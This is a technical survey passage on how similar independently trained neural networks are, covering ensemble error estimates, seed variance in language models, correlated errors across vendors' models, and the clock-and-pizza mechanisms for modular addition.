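Polarization is the share of examples that more than half of the runs get wrong, divided by the probability that two runs drawn at random both get an example wrong. If W is the share of runs that get a given example wrong, that probability is the average of W² over examples. Competent ensembles have a polarization of at most 2.

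The polarization stayed close to 4/3 for several image classifiers on CIFAR-10 across many training settings. All but one of the interpolating networks tested on several datasets had a polarization below 4/3. Kim, Theisen and colleagues conjecture that 4/3 is an upper limit for independently trained interpolating networks.

For an ensemble of N networks, two random draws pick the same network with probability 1/N. In terms of the joint error rate J, their estimate of the vote's error is

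$$e_{\text{vote}}\approx\frac43\left[\frac{\bar e}{N}+\left(1-\frac1N\right)J\right]$$

They measured the quantities on the right-hand side from three networks and extrapolated to larger ensembles on five image test sets. The estimates were very close to the actual error of the vote, while the earlier bounds exceeded the error of a single network.

For a very large ensemble of the ResNet-14 networks in the running pair, the formula gives 4/3 × 5.2%, or about 7.0%. The pattern in Summers and Dinneen's measurements suggested about 6.4%. These figures are closer than one might expect, since the 5.2% comes from a different network, Summers and Dinneen averaged outputs instead of voting, and a network as small as ResNet-14 may not interpolate.

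Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, make a similar forecast for averaged probabilities from only two runs. Let f₁ and f₂ be the probabilities that the two runs give the correct class. They score an ensemble by the squared gap between 1 and its averaged probability for that class. For a very large ensemble, this loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[f_1f_2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[f_1]+1$$

If both networks are always completely certain, f₁ and f₂ are 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to the joint error rate. Two runs can therefore give a rough estimate of how well an ensemble of any number of runs would perform.

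Wang and Wang tested this on 3,000 networks, 100 for each combination of ten designs and three image datasets. The losses predicted from pairs of networks closely matched those of the real ensembles. However, both this method and the vote estimate need labeled examples, so unlike plain disagreement, they can't be used on unlabeled data.

### A larger gain does not mean a better ensemble

Averaging two of Summers and Dinneen's ResNet-10 networks gains nearly three times as much as averaging two of their ResNet-18 networks, but a single ResNet-18 is almost seven points more accurate than the averaged ResNet-10 pair. Choosing members for their diversity would favor the ResNet-10 networks and produce a less accurate ensemble.

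Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. In one set of experiments, they trained the members of each ensemble together and added a loss term that could reward or penalize different predictions, with adjustable strength. They tried four such terms on 574 ensembles, from small networks such as ResNet-8 to larger ones such as ResNet-18.

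Rewarding diversity during training improved 73% of 86 small-network ensembles. Among 134 large-network ensembles, it made 61% worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. Penalizing diversity hurt 56% of the small-network ensembles, while 74% of the large-network ensembles did as well as or better than they did without the penalty. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.1% with a moderate reward for diversity and 70.2% with a strong one.

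Abe and colleagues trace the harm to predictions that are already correct and confident. Two such networks can become more diverse only if at least one of them gets worse. If both give the correct class a probability of 0.99, each has a log loss of 0.01, and so does their average. If one drops to 0.70, averaging improves on the members' mean loss by 0.015, so the pair is more diverse, but the loss of the average rises to 0.17.

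A reward that affected only mistakes would avoid this, but we can't know during training which test images a network will get wrong. In the experiments, an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the images on which the reward raised diversity the most. Large networks make more confident, correct predictions than small ones, so the reward harms them more. The explanation also implies that diversity should do less harm when the output is an unbounded number, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found that large networks trained to predict numbers could benefit from the reward.

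Combining different architectures can also add diversity without making the members worse. From a pool of 304 separately trained networks, Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles, each of four networks with similar performance. Some used a single architecture, but most mixed several. When the members were equally good, the mixed ensembles did slightly better. Choosing better members helped far more, even though the best networks made very similar predictions.

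The reverse was true of random forests, where the most diverse forest performed best. This fits Kuncheva and Whitaker's belief in diversity, which dates from a time when ensembles usually consisted of small models.

### Different features or less noise

Averaging independent runs may help because the runs learned different things about the data, or because each run adds its own random errors to much the same function and averaging cancels them.

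Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, develop a theory of the first kind for data they call multi-view. Suppose a network can identify a car in a photograph by its wheels or by its headlights. Most photographs show both, but a share μ show only one. A network that learns to recognize wheels soon classifies most cars correctly, so the training signal fades before the network learns headlights. It then memorizes the few training photographs it still gets wrong. The random starting weights determine which feature each network learns.

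On new data, such a network should fail on about half of the photographs that show only one feature. Allen-Zhu and Li prove this for a two-layer convolutional network on data with this structure. A single run has an error rate between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, while the average of enough runs has an error rate of at most 0.01μ.

They support the theory by comparing ordinary networks with models that learn only the weights on a fixed set of random features. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100. Distillation means training a new network of the same size to match the ensemble's averaged outputs instead of the labels.

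| | Fixed-feature model | ResNet-28-2 | ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 31.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| Average of ten | 38.3% | 81.1% | 84.7% |
| Several models trained jointly as one sum | 41.5% | 73.2% | 81.8% |
| One model distilled from the ensemble | 31.4% | 78.9% | 83.8% |
| Average of ten distilled models | – | 80.4% | 84.9% |

For the fixed-feature models, training the sum of several models as a single large model works better than averaging separately trained ones, so the extra size accounts for the ensemble's gain. For ResNet-28-2, training the sum does worse than one network alone, although the sum has as many weights as the ensemble. According to the multi-view theory, this is because the joint model also stops learning once it has one feature per class.

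The distillation results are harder to interpret. A single ResNet-28-2 recovers about half of the ensemble's gain, so it has the capacity to represent what the ensemble has learned. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that distillation teaches it the features that an individually trained network missed. But the ensemble's averaged outputs are also less noisy than those of one network, and training on less noisy targets may by itself improve accuracy.

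Another of their arguments is weak. They point out that the accuracy of independent runs on CIFAR-100 varies by only 0.1 to 0.4 points, and infer that variance between runs can't explain a gain of several points. But averaging reduces the variance of the predictions, which can be large even when accuracy is stable, as it is for Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks.

"Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning" tests ensembles on artificial data with Gaussian inputs, no multi-view structure, and labels assigned by another network. Ensembling did not improve accuracy, even when 10% of the labels were wrong, although accuracy varied more between runs than on CIFAR-100. This suggests that the gain from ensembling depends on the structure of the data. Comparing how often the runs disagreed on each dataset would strengthen the argument, because averaging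 can't help runs that give the same answers.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) finds that a larger network gives the same benefits as an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single WideResNet-18-4, which is a larger network, performed almost equally well. Both improved most over a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images. Part of this overlap is unavoidable, since neither can improve much on an image that the single ResNet-18 already classifies correctly and confidently.

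The 2022 study also tested whether ensembles have a special advantage on unfamiliar images. Members disagree more on such images, but when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the individual members were equally unsure, the disagreement was nearly the same on familiar and unfamiliar ones. Ensemble accuracy on shifted data also followed the same trend as single-network accuracy.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) proves that an infinite ensemble of random-feature models, each with more features than training examples, makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that size explains the ensemble gain for models of this kind, whose features are fixed. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether size explains the gain for networks that learn features.

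In the table, one ResNet-28-10, which is five times as wide as a ResNet-28-2 and has about 25 times as many weights, matches the average of ten ResNet-28-2 networks (81.5% against 81.1%). So widening can replace an ensemble even where training a sum of small networks fails. But the wide networks still benefit from averaging, with ten of them gaining 3.2 points over one.

Wang and Wang argue that ensembling and using a larger network work differently even when their losses match, so comparing losses alone would miss the difference. Averaging probabilities leaves the mean probability of the correct class unchanged, because expectation is linear, and improves the loss only by reducing the variation between runs. In Wang and Wang's experiments, a larger network raised that mean.

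None of these comparisons directly tests whether runs learn different features. Jordan's study of 60,000 runs comes closer. If some runs relied on wheels to recognize cars, each of them would tend to miss several cars with only their headlights visible, but Jordan found almost no link between errors on different images. This is evidence against the simplest multi-view account, in which each class has a few features that each decide many images. Runs could still differ in many small features, but on an ordinary test set that would look almost the same as noise.

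## Comparing language models

The same three measures apply to a pair of language models, whose classes are the tens of thousands of tokens in their vocabulary. But the measures mean something different, because most texts have no single correct continuation. After "She opened the", a writer might put "door", "window", "letter" or any of a few hundred other words, and the label is whichever word the writer chose.

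Two language models can agree on the most likely next word and still usually be wrong, because a passage can have many plausible continuations. Suppose writers continue a passage with "door" 11% of the time and with any other word less often. Two well-trained runs will both predict "door", so they never disagree on this text, but they are wrong 89% of the time.

Near-ties cause the opposite problem. If one run gives "door" a probability of 0.11 and "window" 0.10, and another run gives them the reverse, their top predictions differ although their probabilities are almost the same. The top prediction also matters less for language models, since chatbots usually generate text by drawing each token at random according to its probability. Two such draws will mostly differ even if they come from the same model. The excess disagreement used to compare two recipes subtracts this baseline, and for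 two models it equals half the summed squared difference between their probabilities. In the example, the excess disagreement is 0.0001, while the disagreement between top predictions is 1.

### Two seeds of one recipe

Researchers usually score language models by log loss per token, or by perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss. A perplexity of 75 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 75 equally likely tokens.

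Summers and Dinneen repeated their experiment with a small recurrent network, training 100 copies per condition on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. Two copies disagreed on 17.3% of next words, whether they differed only in initial weights or only in the random operations during training. A single copy had a perplexity of 75.49, and averaging the predictions of two copies lowered it by 2.07. This reduces log loss by about 0.028 per word, which means the probability given to the correct next word rises by about 2.8% on average. Changing one bit of one initial weight again produced roughly as much variation as a new seed.

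A model this uncertain presumably gets most next words wrong, so the 17.3% disagreement is far below its error rate, whereas the two are nearly equal for the running pair. Summers and Dinneen left out the logit correlation because there were too many logits to correlate. With a test set of about 82,000 words and a vocabulary of 10,000, each network produces some 820 million logits, compared with 100,000 for CIFAR-10.

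Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked the KL divergence between models trained from different seeds. They followed five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million weights, through training, using five seeds per size and 4,662 tokens of held-out text, and found four phases.

| Training steps | KL divergence between seeds | What the models are learning |
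|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | To use the context |
| From 2,000 on | Falls slowly | To use longer contexts, including copying earlier patterns |

Log loss falls throughout training. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the predictions of models trained from different seeds diverge even as every model improves, because each begins to use context in its own way. In the last phase, larger models' predictions converge again faster. The smallest models' predictions hardly converge, and end training about as far apart as they began.

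Fehlauer and colleagues note that the last phase starts when induction heads form. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The researchers suggest that these heads may stabilize training, but the only evidence is that the two events coincide. The learning rate also rises during the early steps, which may affect the phases.

Agreement between seeds varies widely across tokens, which the average obscures. Models trained from different seeds agree closely on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, their predictions are further apart after training than those of untrained networks. Changing the seed therefore mostly affects a language model's predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives, where the text allows more than one reasonable choice.

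Fehlauer and colleagues used KL divergence instead of correlation because correlation can misrepresent how similar two models' outputs are, a problem that also applies to logits. Earlier studies correlated the models' surprisals, the negative log probabilities of the tokens that occurred. Two untrained models that give every token nearly the same probability have almost identical outputs, but the correlation between their surprisals is near zero. The correlation is near one for two models that predict from word frequencies alone and differ only in how confident they are, although their probabilities differ.

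### A scale for KL divergence

A single KL divergence is hard to interpret without others to compare it to, so Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured it for many kinds of model pairs. They computed the log probability that each model assigns to each of 10,000 whole texts, then subtracted each model's average and each text's average. The KL divergence between two models is approximately half the mean squared difference between their resulting values.

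Let r be the log of the ratio between the probabilities that models p and q give to a text written by p. The average of r is the KL divergence. Since q's probabilities must sum to 1, the average of e⁻ʳ is 1. If r also follows a bell curve, its average must be half its variance, so half the variance estimates the KL divergence. This estimate is less accurate for texts that neither model wrote, like the ones used here. But it needs only the probability of a whole text, so it can compare models that split text into different tokens, which Fehlauer and colleagues' token-by-token method cannot.

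| Pair of models | KL divergence (bits per byte of text) |
|---|---|
| One Pythia model, 1,000 steps apart late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Two seeds of Pythia with 410 million weights | about 0.1 |
| Two sizes of Pythia | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Two models of the same type, such as two Llama models | 0.95 |
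| Two models of any type | 2.2 |

Retraining a language model with a new seed therefore changes it much less than changing its size or developer. The seed figure may be low partly because the texts come from the Pile, which Pythia was trained on. The rounding figure is a median over 50 other models, so it doesn't show that rounding a Pythia model would change it more than retraining it. Kishino and colleagues dropped two of the nine seeds because their loss spiked during training. Fehlauer and colleagues kept one of the two, seed 3, which may raise the divergence they report for the largest size.

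Models with similar average scores can still differ in particular skills. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, a 2026 study of a training method, reports results in its appendix for three seeds of an ordinary model with 3 billion weights. The seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of benchmarks, but their scores spanned 1.6 points on BLiMP, which tests whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

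BLiMP has 67,000 sentence pairs, with 1,000 for each of 67 sentence patterns. If the seeds' errors on different pairs were independent, as Jordan found for images, its scores should vary by less than 0.2 points between seeds, even if two seeds disagreed on half of all pairs. Assuming the study used the whole benchmark, these seeds did differ in grammatical skill, likely because a run that learns one pattern gets many more pairs right.

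*Physics of Language Models* (2025) found the same on other benchmarks, using models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds, even when only the initial weights differed. Perplexity was relatively stable, so two runs with equal log loss may still have different abilities.

### Averaging language models

By Heskes's approximation, averaging two models' logits lowers the log loss by about an eighth of the sum of their KL divergences from each other. The KL divergence between Pythia seeds is 0.1 bits per byte, which at about four bytes per token is 0.4 bits per token, or 0.28 nats. Averaging two seeds' logits should therefore lower the loss by roughly 0.07 nats per token, more than twice the gain per word on Penn Treebank.

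Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured larger gains. They studied how to train the best model from only 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing power. They tried making a single model larger, with carefully tuned weight decay, and also tried training several models with 300 million weights each and averaging their logits. In both cases the loss fell toward a floor, and the excess above that floor shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of weights in the single model or the number of models averaged. The values marked "about" in the table are calculated from their fitted curves.

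| | Log loss per token |
|---|---|
| One model with 300 million weights | about 3.60 |
| One model with 600 million weights | about 3.51 |
| Two models with 300 million weights, averaged | about 3.47 |
| One model, unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of models with 300 million weights | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for averaging | 3.27 |

An average of three such models already went below the floor for a single model of any size. In Abe and colleagues' work on image classifiers, by contrast, one larger network matched an ensemble. The floors are extrapolations, but the estimates varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds, much less than the gap between 3.43 and 3.34.

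The setting favors ensembles because each 300-million-weight model was trained for 16 passes over the same small dataset, which gave each run its own errors that averaging can reduce. A gain of about 0.13 from a second model implies a KL divergence of about 0.5 per token between seeds, nearly twice the Pythia figure. The tuning in the last row is also consistent with this, since the best ensemble members trained for more passes with less weight decay than the best single model, so each fitted its data more closely and was worse alone. Pythia and most large models see far more text with little repetition, and their ensembles probably gain less.

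Kim, Kotha and colleagues also found that varying only the initial weights or only the data order gave most of the gain, which agrees with Summers and Dinneen. They explain the gain by the multi-view theory, in which each run learns different features, but did not test this directly. Training one model with 300 million weights to imitate the averaged outputs of eight kept 83% of the gain. This result has the same two possible explanations as Allen-Zhu and Li's distillation of image classifiers.

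### Measuring similarity between different developers' models

Models from different developers usually split text into different tokens, so one cannot directly compare their next-token probabilities. Most comparisons use multiple-choice questions instead, because every model then chooses from the same few options, one of which is correct.

Goel and colleagues designed CAPA for this purpose. It keeps the structure of Cohen's kappa and error consistency but changes the definition of agreement. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that two models give option o. If each model draws an answer from its own probabilities, the chance that the answers match, averaged over a set D of questions, is

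$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

For the chance term, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models give the correct option. Goel and colleagues imagine two independent models that give these probabilities to the correct option of every question and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. With k options per question,

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1},\qquad \text{CAPA}=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

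Suppose two models answer two questions with four options each, and A is always correct. On the first question, model 1 gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, while model 2 gives A 0.7 and B 0.3. On the second, model 1 gives A 0.2 and B 0.8, while model 2 gives A 0.3 and B 0.7. Their answers match with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.62, on each question. Both models give A an average probability of 0.5, so chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/3, or 0.33, and CAPA is 0.43.

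If model 2 instead puts its 0.7 on option C for the second question, error consistency is still 1, because both models are still right on the first question and wrong on the second, and the metric ignores which wrong answer each one gives. But their answers to the second question now match with probability only 0.06, and CAPA falls to 0.01.

A model compared with an exact copy of itself gets a CAPA score of 1 only if it is certain of every answer. Model 1 compared with itself scores 0.52, because two answers drawn from uncertain probabilities often differ. CAPA therefore also measures confidence, and it would rise if two models became more confident in the answers they already share.

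The best-known finding made with CAPA is that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. Growing confidence could produce some of this trend, but they report consistent trends with other similarity measures. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture may not be enough to avoid it.

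Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their study of correlated errors, using only each model's top answer and not its confidence. Besides the 71 models mentioned earlier, they compared 349 open models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices among the wrong options. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them.

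In a regression on the 71 models, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both get wrong. A shared company adds two points. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises by 13.5 points to about 74%. Accuracy matters less among the open models, where the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared company adds 6.6 and a shared architecture adds 7.6. In both groups, choosing models from different companies offsets little of the similarity between two strong models.

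### What counts as chance

Both studies compare shared mistakes with those expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Exam writers try to avoid such random choices by writing wrong options that tend to attract any test taker with partial knowledge.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how strongly particular wrong options attract models. They had 38 models answer ten benchmarks five times each. For every pair of models, they computed how often two wrong answers to the same question from the other 36 models coincided. This rate was up to 3.2 times what random choices would give.

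The outcome is the share of answer pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer, among pairs in which at least one is wrong. It is the product of joint failure, the chance that both are wrong when at least one is, and error agreement, the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and one gets 30 wrong and the other 20. Both are wrong on 15 of the questions, and on 9 of those they choose the same wrong option. At least one model is wrong on 35 questions, so joint failure is 15/35, or 43%, and error agreement is 9/15, or 60%. The product of these two rates is 9/35, or 26%. If the models' errors were independent, joint failure would be (0.3 × 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06), or 14%.

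The baseline for error agreement is contested. If each question has three wrong options and chance means a random choice among them, the baseline is one third, and the chance-corrected error agreement is (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.40. If the baseline is instead the rate at which other models' wrong answers coincide, and that rate is 60%, the corrected agreement is zero. The corrected product of the joint failure rate and error agreement changes much less, from 0.22 to 0.19, because most of its excess over chance comes from the models failing on the same questions.

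A third baseline accounts for models that favor certain answer positions, such as option C. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) keeps the number of times each model wrongly picks each letter and shuffles those answers across questions. It applies this baseline to four GPT and Claude models on 46 science questions, six of which all four models got wrong. The test has little power, since one of its comparisons uses only 12 shared errors and is not statistically significant.

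| What counts as chance | What the excess still includes |
|---|---|
| Random choice among wrong options (Goel and colleagues; Kim and colleagues) | Tempting options, position habits, shared training |
| Each model's own wrong letters, shuffled across questions (*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) | Tempting options, shared training |
| How often other models' wrong answers coincide (Tieman and Markou) | Only what this pair shares beyond the rest |

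Measured against the last baseline, the average pair of models in Kim and colleagues' data would show almost no excess error agreement, because the baseline is itself close to the average over pairs. If all models absorbed the same misconception from the same web text, the misconception would be counted as a feature of the question. This baseline is right for testing whether two particular models are unusually similar, for example because one was trained on the other's outputs. But someone who wants one model to catch another's mistakes needs to know how often the two models' mistakes coincide for any reason.

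Changing the chance baseline affects the size of agreement scores more than it affects how model pairs rank. On eight benchmarks with fixed options, Tieman and Markou computed both CAPA and their own measure for every pair. CAPA was higher, but the two measures ranked the pairs similarly, with correlations between 0.93 and 1.00. A claim that one pair is more alike than another therefore usually holds under a different baseline, but a claim that models agree "far more than chance" may not.

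### Predicting shared errors from how models write

Tieman and Markou wanted to predict which models fail together without seeing their answers to the benchmark. Their measure rests on file compression. A compressor shortens a text by exploiting its patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take less space together than apart. Let L₁ and L₂ be the compressed lengths of two texts, with L₁ the smaller, and let L₁₂ be the compressed length of the two joined. The normalized compression distance is then

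$$\text{NCD}=\frac{L_{12}-L_1}{L_2}$$

If two responses compress to 600 and 700 bytes separately and to 1,000 bytes together, the distance between them is (1,000 − 600)/700, or about 0.57. This distance was averaged over responses to 100 open-ended prompts, with up to 50 responses per model and prompt.

Response length and the mix of characters also affect the distance. To remove these effects, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response, recomputed the distances, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances did not predict. The remainder reflects the order and structure within responses. They call it inferred generative-process diversity, but it describes the texts and does not identify a process inside the models.

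Pairs of models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation averaged −0.22 over the ten benchmarks, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12, after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how much their responses differed in meaning. It was negative on all ten and held for both joint failure (−0.20) and error agreement (−0.14). When Tieman and Markou resampled models to get an interval for each benchmark, only four of the ten intervals excluded zero.

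A correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks, and it depends on several choices. The raw compression distance gave a correlation of +0.10, so the negative result relies on the shuffling step. The correlation was −0.15 without the control for meaning, and −0.13 and −0.11 with two better methods of measuring meaning. With the gzip compressor it was −0.07, and the interval included zero. Removing each model's own average from both the distance and the shared errors gave a more robust correlation, which stayed negative with every compressor and every measure of meaning.

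Choosing diverse models improves majority voting by a small but useful amount. Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and took the 200 most diverse by their measure. Per 100 questions, these groups gave 72.4 correct and 11.4 wrong answers by majority vote, compared with 71.6 correct and 12.7 wrong for other groups of equal accuracy.

### Why five vendors are not five votes

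Asking several companies' models the same question and taking the majority answer seems like consulting independent experts. The formula for averaging correlated errors, σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] for k models, shows how far it falls short. Independent errors would give σ²/n for n models. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would do as well:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

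*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent votes nine models from seven companies were worth. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, five judges are equivalent to just under two independent votes, and no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%.

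Kohli calculated that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%, and that item difficulty explains only 6.8% of the shortfall. This probably understates the role of difficulty. Kohli sorted items into three levels by how much people disagreed about them, which leaves a lot of variation within each level and may not match what is hard for a model. With ten levels, the explained share doubled to 13.5%. Some of the shared "errors" may also be defensible readings that most of the 100 people did not choose.

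Errors are slightly less correlated between models from different vendors than between models from the same one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models current in mid-2026. On a mix of benchmarks, errors correlated at 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between families. On a harder benchmark, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Errors in repeated answers from the best model were more strongly correlated, at 0.80. Three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. When accuracy differed, however, the weaker models tended to outvote the strong one, and a vote among three models was on average less accurate than its best member.

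Whether a lower correlation helps also depends on how accurate the models are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether statements are true. If the models wrongly accept a false statement with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and these errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

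In one experiment, probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, were used to read the models' judgments. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation. If both models wrongly accept 20% of false statements, a correlation of 0.36 gives a share of 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 gives 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each error rate to 15% gives 6.8%. A more accurate checker can therefore reduce shared errors more than a less correlated one.

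Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without labels. They give both models a statement and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, so the share of pairs on which both models accept both statements is a lower bound on their shared errors. This method misses every case in which both models accept only the false statement.

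With three or more models, knowing every pairwise correlation exactly is not enough to determine the ensembling gain. The table shows which models are wrong on each of four yes-or-no questions, for two groups of three models.

| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A |
| 2 | A and C | B |
| 3 | B and C | C |
| 4 | None | A, B and C |

In both groups, every model errs on half of the questions and every pair shares exactly one error, as expected if the models were independent. Yet a majority vote is right on one question in the first group and on three in the second. Chen proves that, in general, no pairwise measure can determine the rate at which all models fail together. That rate limits the accuracy of any vote or choice among the models' answers, since none can be right when every model is wrong.

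In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations predict. The estimate rests on 17 such problems, so the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with answer options and then without them. When the options were included, each question was answered correctly by at least one model, but without them every model failed the same 10 questions. Models can guess correctly on multiple-choice questions, so studies that use them probably understate how often models from different companies all fail on the same open question.

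## Networks that agree in output but compute differently

Disagreement, logit correlation and ensemble gain all describe the outputs of two networks on a chosen set of inputs. Two networks can give the same answer to every test input but compute it differently, or give very different answers to inputs outside the test set. Networks with the same internal features also sometimes disagree on many inputs.

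### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so one can test a network on all of them.

Many of these networks place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. To compute 10 + 3 on a 12-hour circle, the clock method turns each number into an angle (300° and 90°) and adds the angles, which gives 390°, the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle. Because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, it has to multiply values from the two inputs, which the attention mechanism can do.

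The pizza method uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1 o'clock, it lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. The midpoints of all pairs with this sum fall on one line through the center. Every other sum has its own line, so the lines cut the face into slices. Doubling either 15° or 195° gives 30°, the angle of 1 o'clock. The network can double the angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ReLU units compute absolute values easily.

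The pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. The trained networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

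Let w = 2πk/59, where the whole number k sets how far apart consecutive numbers sit on the circle. For the question a + b, the logits of answer c on one circle are

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula does not depend on the candidate answer c, so for any given input it multiplies all 59 logits by the same positive number. Both methods therefore give the correct answer the highest score on every input, and averaging the two networks changes no prediction.

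Logit correlation does show a difference, but it can be misleading about what kind. The table gives calculated values for idealized networks that each use a single circle.

| | Clock and pizza with the same k | Two clocks with different k |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 0% | 0% |
| Ensemble gain in accuracy | 0 points | 0 points |
| Pearson logit correlation | 0.90 | 0 |

The 0.90 is the mean of the factor |cos| (about 0.64) divided by its root mean square (about 0.71). It is slightly above the running pair's 0.87, although that is a rank correlation. Two clock networks with different k use the same method, but their logits are uncorrelated because they order the wrong answers differently. (k and 59 − k give the same order, so there are 29 distinct circles.) Logit correlation would therefore rate two networks with different methods as much more similar than two with the same method.

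### Tests that separate the methods

The pizza formula leads to a better test. If a network uses the pizza method, the logit of the correct answer should depend on a − b, the distance between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues group the questions by this distance, measure how much the correct answer's logit varies within each group, and divide the average by the logit's variation over all questions. The result, which they call distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the distance explains everything and near 1 if it explains nothing. The test uses only the logits, but it requires knowing which pattern to look for.

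Another test, which requires access to the network's internals, measures whether a small change to the stored vector for a affects a logit in the same way as the same change to the vector for b. The pizza method adds the two vectors first, so the two effects should be the same. In the clock method, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other.

Researchers can also compare networks by removing part of each one and checking what it then gets wrong. Zhong and colleagues kept only three of the circles in each network's stored numbers and retested its accuracy.

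| | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the effects of a and b | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

With a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network failed completely at certain distances between a and b. The networks disagree only when damaged, in a pattern that reflects how each one works.

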